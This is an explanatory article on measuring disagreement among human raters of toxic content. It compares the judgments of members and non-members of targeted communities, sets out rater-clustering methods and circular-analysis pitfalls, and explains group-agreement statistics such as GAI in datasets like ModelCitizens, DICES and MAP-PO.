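Perspective API did worst on posts about Black people, while o4-mini did worst on posts about Latino people and best on posts about Black people. With about 84 test posts per community, a score of 65 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

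The researchers suggest that existing systems may do badly because their developers relied too much on non-members' labels. Their results don't fit this explanation well. Non-members flagged more posts than members did, but the dedicated detectors flagged too few, and Perspective API's F1 was only 0.21. The paper also doesn't report how accurately the systems matched non-members' ratings, so it's unclear whether they match those any better than members' ratings.

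Training Llama 3.1 8B on either members' or non-members' labels improved its accuracy. Accuracy rose from 64.3 percent before training to 72.3 percent with non-members' labels, 74.9 percent with the majority label of both groups, and 75.2 percent with members' labels. The last two results differ by only two posts out of 669, even though the test used members' labels.

### Conflicting evidence on who flags more

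*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) found that raters reported more violations than non-members when their own group was the target. Red teamers deliberately tried to get a chatbot to produce hate speech or stereotypes about groups defined by race and gender, and other raters judged whether it had broken the rules. Members of the attacked group reported a violation in 45 percent of cases.

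For non-members, the paper's text gives 30 percent but its table of results gives 39 percent. The table also gives 41 percent for both hate speech and stereotypes, so the true figure is probably about 40 percent. The difference between members and non-members was statistically significant only for hate speech (50 percent for members and 41 percent for non-members). For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 percent. Only 17 percent of the dialogues had raters from both groups, so differences between dialogues may explain part of the gap.

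Giorgi and colleagues compared members' labels with other raters' labels of the same posts for 29 identities and found only a mild tendency for members to flag more. The labels differed significantly for 16 identities, with members seeing more hate in ten cases and less in six. If both directions were equally likely, members would see more hate in at least ten of 16 cases about 23 percent of the time, so this count is weak evidence for any general tendency.

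Most of the differences were also small. Giorgi and colleagues measured them on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that members give the more severe label in half of disagreements. Most scores were between −0.25 and 0.25. At 0.25, members give the more severe label in about 63 percent of disagreements. A few groups differed much more, including transgender people, seniors and Mormons.

### What could explain the difference

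A different mix of posts could change which group flags more, even if the raters' standards stayed the same. Suppose members flag 90 percent of real attacks on their community and 10 percent of harmless posts, while non-members flag 75 percent and 30 percent. If 80 percent of the posts are attacks, members flag 74 percent overall and non-members 66 percent. If only 40 percent are attacks, members flag 42 percent and non-members 48 percent.

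The idea that members are better at telling attacks from harmless language fits the studies reasonably well, because *STAR* used dialogues in which people were trying to provoke hateful output, whereas most posts in *ModelCitizens* are harmless. Earlier research also supports this idea. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites a finding that women were more likely than men to label posts about gender as sexist, and evidence that raters unfamiliar with African American English were more likely to label posts in that dialect as racist.

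The mix of posts doesn't explain why posts about Asian people were an exception in *ModelCitizens*. One possibility is that stereotypes about Asian people often sound like compliments. Weidinger and colleagues read raters' explanations and found that members more often objected to "positive" stereotypes and indirect references to the group, while non-members more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive statement.

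Raters' stereotypes may affect what they notice. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that novice raters were less alert to hate speech about groups they considered less competent. This could make non-members miss attacks on some communities. But Americans often stereotype Asian people as highly competent, so this explanation predicts the opposite of the result for Asian people in *ModelCitizens*.

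Members may also flag more content out of loyalty to their community. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) describes five experiments in which people saw mock comments aimed at their own side or the opposing one. In the first, 316 Democrats and Republicans read 24 abusive and 24 mildly critical comments that were identical except for the name of the party. The other experiments concerned vaccination, climate change and abortion. Across the five, participants were 17 to 63 percent more likely to flag abuse of their own side than abuse of the opposing one.

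Greater knowledge of coded insults can't explain this result, because the wording was the same for both sides. But the groups were political, and loyalty may have less effect on how people judge attacks on a race or religion. Loyalty also can't explain why members flagged less than non-members in *ModelCitizens*.

### Whether members' judgments should be the standard

The *ModelCitizens* paper recommends treating members' ratings as the gold standard for detecting toxicity. One reason is members' lived experience. Weidinger and colleagues describe it as a form of expertise and compare it to the medical training of the doctors who judged the chatbot's health advice. They also argue that affected communities' judgments have greater legitimacy because these are the people the content hurts.

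If members know more, they might also agree with one another more. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion in tweets written in African American English, found that pairs of community members often agreed more than pairs of outsiders, but the largest reported difference in kappa was only 0.07.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found much less agreement about reclaimed slurs, words that some members of a targeted community now use with pride or affection. Black, LGBTQ+ and female raters each judged 100 posts containing a slur against their own community. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Alpha averaged 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 for the three slurs across all questions. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 when raters were asked whether they would report a post as hate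 speech if a member of the targeted community had written it.

Only six to nine people rated each slur, and the researchers recruited all of them through AI research networks. The study therefore can't show how common each opinion is in these communities, but it shows that members with similar professional backgrounds can disagree widely. Some of the disagreement came from missing context. For example, two raters disagreed about a tweet mentioning a "lemonade moment" because only one of them thought it referred to Beyoncé.

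Ratings also depended on whether raters imagined that a community member or an outsider had written the post. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective API's scores with the share of raters who would report each post. The average difference was 0.30 for imagined members and 0.22 for imagined outsiders. For the slur against Black people, the differences were 0.42 and 0.14. A detector can therefore roughly match members' judgments of outsiders' posts while flagging posts that members consider acceptable from one another.

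Another objection is that a few raters have to stand in for a whole community and may not represent it. In *ModelCitizens*, 90 percent of the Jewish members were men and 97 percent of the Black members were Christian. Only three members of the targeted community rated each post. If 70 percent of a community would call a post toxic, at least two of three randomly chosen members will call it harmless about 22 percent of the time.

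The case for deferring to members is also stronger for some communities than others. SAJ-MTL lets a developer choose how much weight to give each rater group for each target without retraining the model. In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to the group that matched the target, which made white raters the authority on posts about white people. Standpoint theory doesn't support deferring to white raters in this way, because it ties special knowledge to oppression.

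These weights can change how the model labels a post. Suppose the model predicts a 70 percent chance that an Asian rater would call a post about Asian people toxic, 40 percent each for a Black rater and a Latino rater, and 30 percent for a white rater. The model labels the post toxic if all the weight is on Asian raters, but harmless if the four groups are weighted equally, because the average is then 45 percent.

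The right standard also depends on the instructions. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends recruiting people with an insider's perspective when raters have some freedom to decide what counts as hate, but accepts other raters when the task leaves little room for personal judgment.

Overall, the evidence supports giving members priority when the evaluator is looking for attacks on a historically targeted community and the raters must use their own judgment. But the evaluator should score the model against each member's rating instead of combining the ratings into a single "member label". The evaluator should also report the non-member score beside the member score, because a low member score on its own might only mean that the posts are hard to judge.

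Posts that target several groups need an additional rule for who counts as a member. *ModelCitizens* classifies a post telling women not to wear a hijab as being about Muslims, which makes a Christian woman a non-member even though the post is also about women. Counting anyone who belongs to either group would include both her and a Muslim man. Counting only people who belong to both would leave only Muslim women, who are harder to recruit. Reporting separate scores for Muslims and for women keeps the groups larger but can hide the views of Muslim women. Raters may also be uncomfortable judging some of these posts. In the study of reclaimed slurs, one person felt this way about posts that also contained slurs against communities they didn't belong to.

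Many posts target no community, such as those that contain only swearing or threaten an individual for personal reasons. Evaluators have to leave these posts out of a comparison between members and non-members, and group the raters another way. For swearing, ideology would be a reasonable choice, since conservatives in the study by Sap and colleagues found it more offensive than liberals did.

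## Grouping raters by how they rate

Many datasets record only an ID number for each rater and the labels that person gave. An evaluator can still group these raters by running a clustering algorithm on their labels, without guessing in advance whether age, ideology or something else divides them. The moral clusters in D3CODE, by contrast, came from questionnaire answers.

### Clustering by pairwise agreement

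The most direct method is to measure how well each pair of raters agrees and put people with similar patterns of agreement together. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, do this in four steps:

1. Put the labels in a table with one row per rater and one column per item, leaving a blank where a rater did not label an item.
2. For each pair of raters, find the items that both labeled and calculate Cohen's kappa on those items.
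3. Subtract kappa from 1 to get the distance between the two raters.
4. Use the distances to sort the raters into clusters with k-means.

For example, two raters label the same 50 comments. Each calls 25 toxic, and they agree on 40. Their raw agreement is 0.80 and chance would produce 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60 and the distance is 0.40. K-means needs positions rather than distances, but an analyst can use a rater's list of distances to all the other raters as a position. K-means then puts two raters in the same cluster if they agree and disagree with the same other raters.

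In one of the datasets, 11 people labeled the sentiment of tweets in Nigerian Pidgin, with at least three people per tweet. The method sorted the 11 people into clusters of three, three and five. Of 11,207 training tweets, one cluster labeled 9,736 and another only 1,266, so a score for the second cluster would describe the model's performance on about a ninth of the tweets.

Belay and colleagues trained a model for each cluster and combined the models' votes. This worked better than combining one model per rater on 11 of the 15 datasets where they compared the two. But they scored both against the majority label, so the result shows that clusters are an efficient way to train models but doesn't show that each cluster holds a distinct view.

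The method requires raters to share items, because kappa is undefined for two people who never labeled the same item. Belay and colleagues leave open how to handle such raters.

### Clustering by rating habits

An analyst can avoid most of this problem by summarizing each person's habits in a few numbers. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* for MAP-PO, a system that trains a separate language model to reproduce the labels of each rater cluster. Their data included 3,260 English tweets that 348 people had labeled as sexist or not. The raters worked in 58 teams of six, and each team labeled its own batch of about 57 tweets. Only 1.4 percent of possible rater pairs were on the same team, so the researchers could not group raters by how often each pair agreed.

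Mohammadi and colleagues described each rater by three features:

- the share of tweets that the rater labeled sexist
- how often the rater agreed with the majority of the team
- label entropy, which is 1 if the rater split the tweets evenly between the two labels and approaches 0 if the rater nearly always chose the same one

They put the features on a common scale and ran k-means, which produced three clusters:

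| Cluster | Raters | Tweets labeled sexist | Agreement with the team majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-flagging | 75 | 22% | 87% |
| Middle | 224 | 44% | 87% |
| High-flagging | 49 | 64% | 72% |

These are really clusters in two dimensions. Entropy follows mathematically from the share of tweets a rater flags, so that share counts twice.

The clusters had no significant association with any single demographic variable (gender, age, ethnicity, education or country). Cramér's V was 0.13 for ethnicity and below 0.07 for gender and age. This rules out strong associations but not weak ones, because with 348 raters, three clusters and two genders, V would have to exceed about 0.13 to reach significance. Mohammadi and colleagues tested each variable separately, so a combination such as young women could still be more common in one cluster.

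Because the raters worked in small teams, only 30 percent of the tweets had raters from all three clusters. An evaluator might fill the gaps with a model that imitates the missing cluster, but MAP-PO shows that such a model can flag tweets at a very different rate from the cluster it imitates. When the researchers trained each model further on only its cluster's labels for disputed tweets, the low-flagging model labeled 1.5 percent of test tweets sexist and the high-flagging model labeled 95 percent. Simpler training that included tweets on which the clusters agreed kept both models within about one percentage point of the real rates.

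### Clustering by value profiles

Features based on rating habits don't capture what the texts were about. One rater might object to jokes about women drivers and another to insults aimed at feminists, but if both flag 40 percent of the tweets and agree with the majority equally often, their features are identical.

An earlier method used the texts as well. Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, trained neural networks to predict each person's label for each text, then clustered the networks' internal representations of these judgments. They looked at demographics only afterwards. In data on global warming, one cluster was 66 percent Republican, compared with 21 percent of the raters. The method clusters judgments instead of people, so one rater can appear in several clusters, but group scores need each rater to be in one group. Some versions also produced clusters based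 mostly on rater IDs or similar sentences. The researchers had to inspect clusters by hand to check whether they reflected opinions.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, cluster people and give each cluster a written description. They first divide each rater's ratings into a part for fitting and a held-out part. A language model reads the fitting part and writes a value profile to explain it. A second model, the decoder, learns to predict ratings from an item and a profile. The clustering then works as follows:

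1. Pick 100 profiles at random as candidates.
2. Have the decoder predict the rating of every item under every candidate profile, as a set of probabilities.
3. For each rater and candidate, add up −log(p) over the rater's fitting ratings, where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the rating the person actually chose. This total is the loss, and a lower loss means a better fit.
4. Search for the few profiles that give the lowest total loss when each rater joins the best-fitting one.

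A rater might label three comments toxic, harmless and toxic. Under one profile, the decoder gives those labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, for a loss of 1.27 (using natural logarithms). Under another, it gives them 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, for a loss of 2.63, so the first profile fits this rater better.

The next table shows invented losses for four raters and three candidate profiles, from which the analyst wants to keep two:

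| Rater | Profile A | Profile B | Profile C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 11 | 18 | 13 |
| 3 | 19 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 13 |

The search is greedy, making the best single change available at each step. If it starts with A and C, raters 1 and 2 join A, raters 3 and 4 join C, and the total loss is 46. It then keeps A and replaces C with B, which lowers the total to 40. No replacement for A lowers it further, so the search stops. C would be the best choice for a single cluster because it fits all the raters fairly well, but A and B work better as a pair because each fits half the raters closely. There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight profiles from 100, so the greedy search is much faster than checking them all, though it can miss the best set.

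A new rater joins the cluster whose profile gives the lowest loss on the ratings of theirs used for fitting. Raters don't need to have rated any of the same items, because the decoder compares each person with a profile instead of with other people. In the experiments, the clusters carried more information about held-out ratings than the best demographic grouping of similar size.

| Method | Do raters need to share items? | What describes a cluster |
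|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | Yes, with many of the others | A list of members |
| Rating habits (MAP-PO) | Only with enough people to form a majority | Average habits |
| Value profiles | No | A written profile |

Sorensen and colleagues count *Voices in a Crowd* among the methods that need raters to share items.

### Choosing the number of clusters

In all three methods, the analyst chooses the number of clusters. Belay and colleagues set it to the smallest number of raters that any item has, preferring odd numbers to make ties between the clusters' votes less likely. They also consider the available computing power. These rules are sensible for training models, but the number of raters per item doesn't determine how many points of view the raters hold.

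Mohammadi and colleagues began with a standard measure of fit, the silhouette score. For each rater, let a be the average distance to other members of the same cluster and b the average distance to members of the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

The average over all raters is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. For the English raters, the highest average was 0.43, with three clusters. This is below the 0.5 threshold that Vitsakis and colleagues use for moderately good clusters.

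For 390 people who labeled Spanish tweets, the silhouette score preferred two clusters. The researchers chose three after looking at other measures:

| Clusters | Silhouette | Average distance of a rater's flagging rate from the cluster average | Smallest gap between clusters' flagging rates | Share of raters in the smallest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.465 | 9.9 points | 18.8 points | 19% |
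| 3 | 0.349 | 5.9 points | 20.4 points | 17% |
| 4 | 0.355 | 6.7 points | 2.4 points | 14% |

With two clusters, one contained people who flagged anywhere from 7 to 89 percent of their tweets, so a single model could hardly imitate them all. Using three clusters solved this problem and also matched the number of clusters for English. With four clusters, two had almost the same flagging rate.

The reasons are good given the goal of building MAP-PO. But all of them except cluster size and the match with English concern flagging rates, so they favor clusters that differ in how much people flag. An analyst who cared more about compact clusters could have defended using two clusters.

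The choice of features matters just as much. When the researchers left out the flagging rate, the best silhouette scores rose to 0.50 for English and 0.60 for Spanish. But those clusters suited the researchers' purpose less well, because entropy is the same for someone who flags 20 percent of tweets as for someone who flags 80 percent. With three clusters, the Spanish raters' new groups barely resembled the old ones, scoring 0.14 on an index where 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than chance.

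So the evaluator still chooses the groups, even though an algorithm assigns raters to them. The evaluator should choose the features and the rule for setting the number of clusters before computing any group scores, then report whether the worst-group score changes much with one more or one fewer cluster.

### Scoring on the ratings that formed the groups

The worst mistake in using clusters is to form them from raters' agreement with the model and then report each cluster's agreement with it on the same items. Some raters will have agreed with the model less often than others by chance. Clustering puts these raters together and makes the chance result look like a group difference.

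Consider 100 identical raters, each with a 70 percent chance of agreeing with the model on any item. Each person labels 40 items. The standard deviation of their observed agreement is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 40) = 0.072

The evaluator splits them at the median. In a roughly normal distribution, the average of each half lies √(2 ÷ π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from the overall average. The two group scores are therefore:

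lower half: 0.70 − 0.80 × 0.072 = 0.64

upper half: 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.072 = 0.76

The gap of 0.12 is entirely an artifact, but it is about eight times its standard error, so it would be highly significant in an ordinary test. Splitting the same raters into four groups widens the gap, with scores of about 0.61 in the lowest group and 0.79 in the highest. With two groups and 400 items per person instead of 40, the gap narrows but remains, with scores of 0.68 and 0.72.

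Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) call this circular analysis in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. Their remedy is to form the groups from one part of the data and test them on another, such as different trials from the same participants. For raters, this means setting aside a random portion of each person's ratings, forming the clusters from the rest, keeping the membership fixed, and scoring the model only on the held-out ratings. If the 100 identical raters each label another 40 items, both groups have an expected score of 0.70, and the gap between their scores will usually be below 0.03.

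A real difference still shows up in this test. If half the raters truly agree with the model 60 percent of the time and the other half 80 percent, a median split on 40 items puts about 8 percent of the raters in the wrong group. The gap on held-out ratings is then about 0.17, slightly below the true 0.20.

Setting aside some raters instead of some ratings doesn't solve the problem. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, simulated 100 points from a single cloud with no groups in it. K-means still divided them into three clusters with clearly different averages, and an ordinary test found such differences significant far too often. The same thing happened when they clustered some of the points and tested the others, because each new point had to be assigned to a cluster by its own values before it could be used in the test. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective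 Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, report the same problem for another family of clustering algorithms. Both papers offer corrected tests, but holding out ratings is simpler, and Chen and Witten's test assumes normally distributed noise, which yes-or-no labels don't have.

The evaluation can be circular even when the clustering does not use the model's outputs. A model that labels every tweet "not sexist" agrees with each rater on exactly the tweets the rater did not flag, so clustering raters by flagging rate is the same as clustering them by agreement with this model. Its agreement with the three English clusters would be roughly 78, 56 and 36 percent. MAP-PO also uses agreement with the majority as a clustering feature. Any model that reproduced the majority labels would score worst with the high-flagging cluster, partly because low agreement with the majority helped define that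 cluster.

The MAP-PO evaluation is partly circular. Mohammadi and colleagues held out whole teams for testing, but each person had labeled only one batch. As a result, the labels used to assign a test rater to a cluster were also the ones that the cluster's model had to predict.

### Clusters that reflect strictness or carelessness

Held-out ratings can show that a difference between clusters persists, but not that the raters form distinct types. If people vary smoothly in how readily they call something toxic, splitting them into two groups along that range also produces a persistent difference. Medical researchers call this the salsa effect. *Data-driven segmentation of type 2 diabetes mellitus patients* describes it as finding "mild, medium and hot" versions of one pattern instead of different patterns.

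The effect is common in research on depression. *Data-driven subtypes of major depressive disorder* reviewed ten studies that sorted a total of 3,270 patients into classes by their symptoms. In 62 of the 71 significant differences between classes, the more severely ill class scored higher. All nine exceptions involved bodily symptoms, such as fatigue, and came from the two largest samples. Differences in kind may therefore exist but require large samples to detect.

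Rater clusters seem to follow the same pattern. The MAP-PO clusters differ mainly in how much people flag. Sorensen and colleagues divided the raters of DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, into two clusters. One cluster's profile included "High tolerance for offensive language" and the other's included "Sensitivity to potential harm". With four clusters, a more specific idea, "Context and intent matter", appeared.

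Strictness is worth measuring, since a permissive model serves people with low tolerance badly. But if clusters differ only in strictness, an evaluator could order raters by flagging rate instead of clustering them. The evaluator can test for this by checking whether low-flagging raters object to some items that high-flagging raters accept. If they rarely do, raters in different clusters share one standard and differ in how strictly they apply it.

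Carelessness is harder to rule out. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, acknowledge that there is no easy way to tell whether a person chose a label by mistake or for subjective reasons. Strict and careless raters can have the same flagging rate. If half of the comments are attacks, a strict rater who flags 95 percent of attacks and 40 percent of harmless comments flags 67.5 percent overall. A careless rater who flags 70 percent of attacks and 65 percent of harmless comments also flags 67.5 percent.

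*STABLEVAL* (2026), a method for evaluating AI systems with inconsistent raters, separates these cases by estimating how often each person gives each label at each true level of quality. The strict rater's labels depend heavily on the true level, while the careless rater's labels barely depend on it. However, the method assumes that every item has a true level, so a minority who consistently recognize an insult that others miss could look unreliable.

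Arithmetic suggests that the high-flagging raters in MAP-PO were mostly not careless. In the English test data, the majority called about 39 percent of the tweets sexist. If the same was true of the tweets these 49 people saw, someone who flags 64 percent must disagree with the majority on at least 25 percent, so agreement can be at most 75 percent. Their actual agreement was 72 percent, so they flagged nearly everything the majority did, plus other tweets. Flagging 64 percent of tweets at random would give about 47 percent agreement, or somewhat more because a rater's own vote counts toward the majority.

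### Whether clusters last

Clusters might also change when the same people rate new items. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) offers some evidence from a related task, judging emotion in speech. The researchers matched each new rater to the most similar of 1,998 existing raters, and repeated the search 30 times with different random seeds and divisions of the data. The matches for a new rater varied as much as if they had been picked at random, with equal chances, from five to seven people, depending on the dataset. Completely unstable matching would have produced 30 different people. Clusters should be steadier than individual matches, because a rater can have a new nearest neighbor and stay in the same cluster.

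Flagging rates appear fairly stable in the MAP-PO data. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 16 points among English raters. If the tweets were assigned to teams at random, labeling only 57 of them would produce a standard deviation of about 6.5 points by chance, which accounts for roughly a sixth of the variance. Most of the variation between raters is therefore not due to chance, but a rater near the boundary between two clusters could easily land in the other one with a different batch of tweets.

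An evaluator can test whether the groups are stable by clustering the raters twice, using a different half of the items each time, and counting how many raters change groups. Clustering them again on a new topic is a harder test. Mohammadi and colleagues studied only sexism, and people who are quick to see sexism may not be as quick to see racism.

### Communities that nobody knows they belong to

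Unlike women over 60, members of a cluster of raters who flag little can't recognize themselves in their group's score. They have never met, may have nothing in common besides how they rate, and have no organization to speak for them.

Value profiles reduce this problem because people can read them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people change a profile after a model infers it. They compare this to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's idea of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. A rater who reads "High tolerance for offensive language" might accept it or object that they tolerate swearing but not slurs.

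They also give a moral argument for representing people by their values, based on luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose. People don't choose where they are born or how much money their parents have, but they can choose at least some of their values. It may therefore be fairer to represent them by values they endorse on reflection than by a category they were born into.

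The argument works only if the person endorses the profile. A profile is a guess, and several sets of values could explain the same ratings. The problem is worse for clusters, because a cluster's profile is one of the 100 candidates, each of which the language model wrote from a single rater's answers. For most members, the profile describes someone else and happens to predict their ratings.

Raters also have not yet confirmed that the profiles describe them. Sorensen and colleagues tested whether the profiles make sense by showing a language model two profiles and asking which one went with a given prediction. It was right 80 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. This shows that the decoder responds predictably to profiles, but the researchers leave it to future work to test whether people feel well represented.

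The argument also doesn't apply to every cluster or purpose. A habit of flagging many tweets is not a value that anyone has endorsed, so the argument doesn't support the MAP-PO clusters. An evaluator looking for discrimination has a reason to check groups defined by race or sex because people did not choose these traits. Sorensen and colleagues agree that demographic information remains important for measuring disparities.

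To give raters a say, an evaluator could show them their profiles before computing any scores and let them edit the text, move to another cluster or withdraw. This would need separate consent, because some people may not want a model to infer their values at all. Some edited profiles will predict a person's ratings less well than the originals did. The evaluator should use the profile that the rater endorses when the purpose is to represent opinion, but the inferred profile is more useful for explaining disagreement. A mismatch between the two may show that the rater understood the instructions differently.

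## Testing whether a grouping accounts for disagreement

An evaluator can sort raters by census category, questionnaire answer or cluster. Any of these divisions will show some difference between groups, so the evaluator also has to test whether people in the same group rate alike. One test compares agreement among a group's members with agreement between members and raters outside the group. Another checks whether including a rater's group in a model improves its predictions of ratings it was not trained on.

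### Agreement within a group and with outsiders

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, take the first approach. They measure agreement within a group using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two members of the group give the same item different labels. Expected disagreement is how often they would differ if the same labels were dealt out to the items at random. Cross-replication reliability (XRR) is the same calculation for pairs made up of one member and one outsider. The group association index (GAI) is the ratio of the two:

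GAI = alpha within the group ÷ XRR with everyone else

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied this to DICES-350, a version of the chatbot safety dataset in which every rater judged all 350 conversations. They used the 104 U.S. raters who remained after the dataset's makers removed 19 as unreliable. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a rater who answered "unsafe" to any of them was counted as judging the whole conversation unsafe.

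For the nine white men, alpha was 0.218 and XRR was 0.173, so their GAI, the ratio of the two, was about 1.26. Corrected for chance, agreement between two white men was about a quarter higher than agreement between a white man and someone outside the group, but it was still low. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. If those were the only two labels, two white men would differ on 37.5 percent of conversations by chance, and an alpha of 0.218 would mean they actually differed on about 29 percent.

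### The permutation test

Nine people picked at random will sometimes agree unusually well. An ordinary significance test can't say how often, because it assumes independent observations, and ratings by the same person or of the same conversation are related. Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test instead:

1. Calculate the GAI for the real group.
2. Shuffle the raters' demographic profiles, leaving their ratings untouched, so that nine random people become the "white men".
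3. Calculate the GAI for this random group.
4. Repeat many times and count how often the random value is more extreme than the real one.

That share is the p-value. Testing many groups produces some low p-values by luck, so they apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a threshold. With 20 tests, the threshold is 0.05 × 1/20 = 0.0025 for the smallest, 0.05 × 2/20 = 0.005 for the next, and so on. The largest p-value that meets its threshold is declared significant, along with all the smaller ones.

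*GRASP* calculates each p-value by counting only the random groups whose results are above the real one if it is high, or below it if it is low. A meaningless group therefore has a 10 percent chance of a p-value under 0.05, rather than 5 percent. An evaluator who wants the usual 5 percent rate should double the p-values.

### Results for DICES-350

No gender or age group stood out on its own. The differences appeared when the researchers combined gender with race:

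| Group | Raters | Alpha within group | XRR | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.071 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.916 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 (significant after correction) |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 (significant before correction) |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 (significant before correction) |
| Asian men | 12 | 0.193 | 0.188 | 1.024 |
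| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 (significant before correction) |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 (significant before correction) |

White men had the highest GAI and Asian women the lowest significant one. Four multiracial women had a GAI of 0.312, but random groups of four vary so much that this could easily be chance. White men scored above 1 and white women below it. Grouping by race alone hid this difference, giving a GAI of 0.908 for all white raters.

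Of the 20 groups tested, six had a p-value below 0.05, compared with about two expected by chance. Only the result for white men remained significant after the correction. The six results are not independent, since Latina women also belong to the Latino group, which was significant as a whole. The excess still suggests that some of the differences are real, but it doesn't show which ones.

How cohesive a group appears also depends on the measure of agreement. Prabhakaran and colleagues repeated the analysis with plurality size, the average share of a group that picks its most common answer. White raters' plurality size of 0.744 was significantly higher than that of random groups, but their alpha of 0.145 was lower than expected. Usually answering "safe" raises a group's plurality size, while alpha largely discounts this kind of agreement. The researchers attribute white men's cohesion to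 their preference for "safe", which explains their plurality size of 0.835 better than their alpha.

*GRASP* compares groupings by the highest GAI in each, which is 1.05 for age, 1.07 for gender, 1.14 for race and 1.26 for race combined with gender. The highest value is a useful guide to recruitment but a biased way to choose between groupings, because a grouping with many small groups is more likely to produce a high value by chance. It also ignores low values, such as the 0.540 for Asian women.

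*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of a different task, found another pattern. It asked 637 people to judge how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were, with roughly equal numbers of people in each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Most GAI values were close to 1. The highest were 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z and 1.30 for Black millennials, both significant after correction. White men scored 1.02, East Asian women 1.05 and South Asian women 1.15. A group that stood out in DICES-350 may therefore not stand out elsewhere.

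### What a value below 1 means

When the GAI is below 1, members agree with outsiders more than with one another. Suppose a group has two members, one strict and one lenient. Of 100 comments, the strict member flags 60 and the lenient one flags 20 of those 60. Every outsider flags the same 40 of the 60, including the lenient member's 20. The two members differ on 40 comments, but each differs from the outsiders on only 20. Corrected for chance, agreement is 0.17 within the group (alpha) and 0.58 with outsiders (XRR), so the GAI is about 0.29.

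Averaging these two members' agreement with a model would describe neither of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret low values as a sign that the group contains subgroups that have more in common with outsiders. The evaluator would next look for an attribute that separates these subgroups.

Carelessness can produce the same result. Suppose three of nine members answer at random, with the same overall share of "unsafe" labels as everyone else, and the other six rate just as outsiders do. Only 15 of the 36 pairs within the group consist of two attentive people, compared with two-thirds of the pairs that match a member with an outsider. The GAI is then (15 ÷ 36) ÷ (6 ÷ 9) = 0.625, and with four careless members it falls to 0.50. The value for Asian women lies between these. The earlier removal of unreliable raters makes this explanation less likely for DICES-350, but the index can't rule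 it out. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that separating valuable from unwanted disagreement needs further work.

High GAI values also need checking. In D3CODE, the dataset of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries, raters over 50 from the region covering East and Southeast Asia had a GAI of 2.23, the highest of any group in the *GRASP* analysis. The ratio was high because they agreed so little with everyone else (0.061); their agreement with one another (0.137) was not unusual for a group of that size. Reporting alpha and XRR beside the GAI lets readers see this.

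### Usable information

The prediction test asks how much a model learns from being told a rater's group. Sorensen and colleagues use it to compare several descriptions of a rater, and it works like this for a grouping:

1. Divide the raters into a training half and a test half.
2. Train a language model to predict the training raters' ratings from the items alone.
3. Train a second copy of the model that also sees each rater's group.
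4. Have both copies predict the test raters' held-out ratings, and calculate each copy's average loss, the same −log(p) measure that the clustering of value profiles uses.

usable information = average loss without the group − average loss with it

The loss uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. On the full DICES dataset of 990 conversations, the loss was 0.668 without rater information and 0.605 when the model's input included which of two profile clusters a rater belonged to. The difference, 0.064 before rounding, corresponds to raising the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right answer from 51 to 55 percent. An uninformative grouping scores about zero, and it can score slightly below zero if the model learns a pattern that doesn't hold for new raters.

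This test doesn't require raters to share items, whereas *GRASP* needs many pairs of raters who labeled the same items. The test gives one number for the entire grouping, so a small group with a high GAI can contribute almost nothing to it. For example, 9 of the 104 raters in DICES-350 are white men. If knowing that someone is a white man reduced the loss on his ratings by 0.05, this would add only 0.05 × 9 ÷ 104 = 0.004 to the average gain across all raters.

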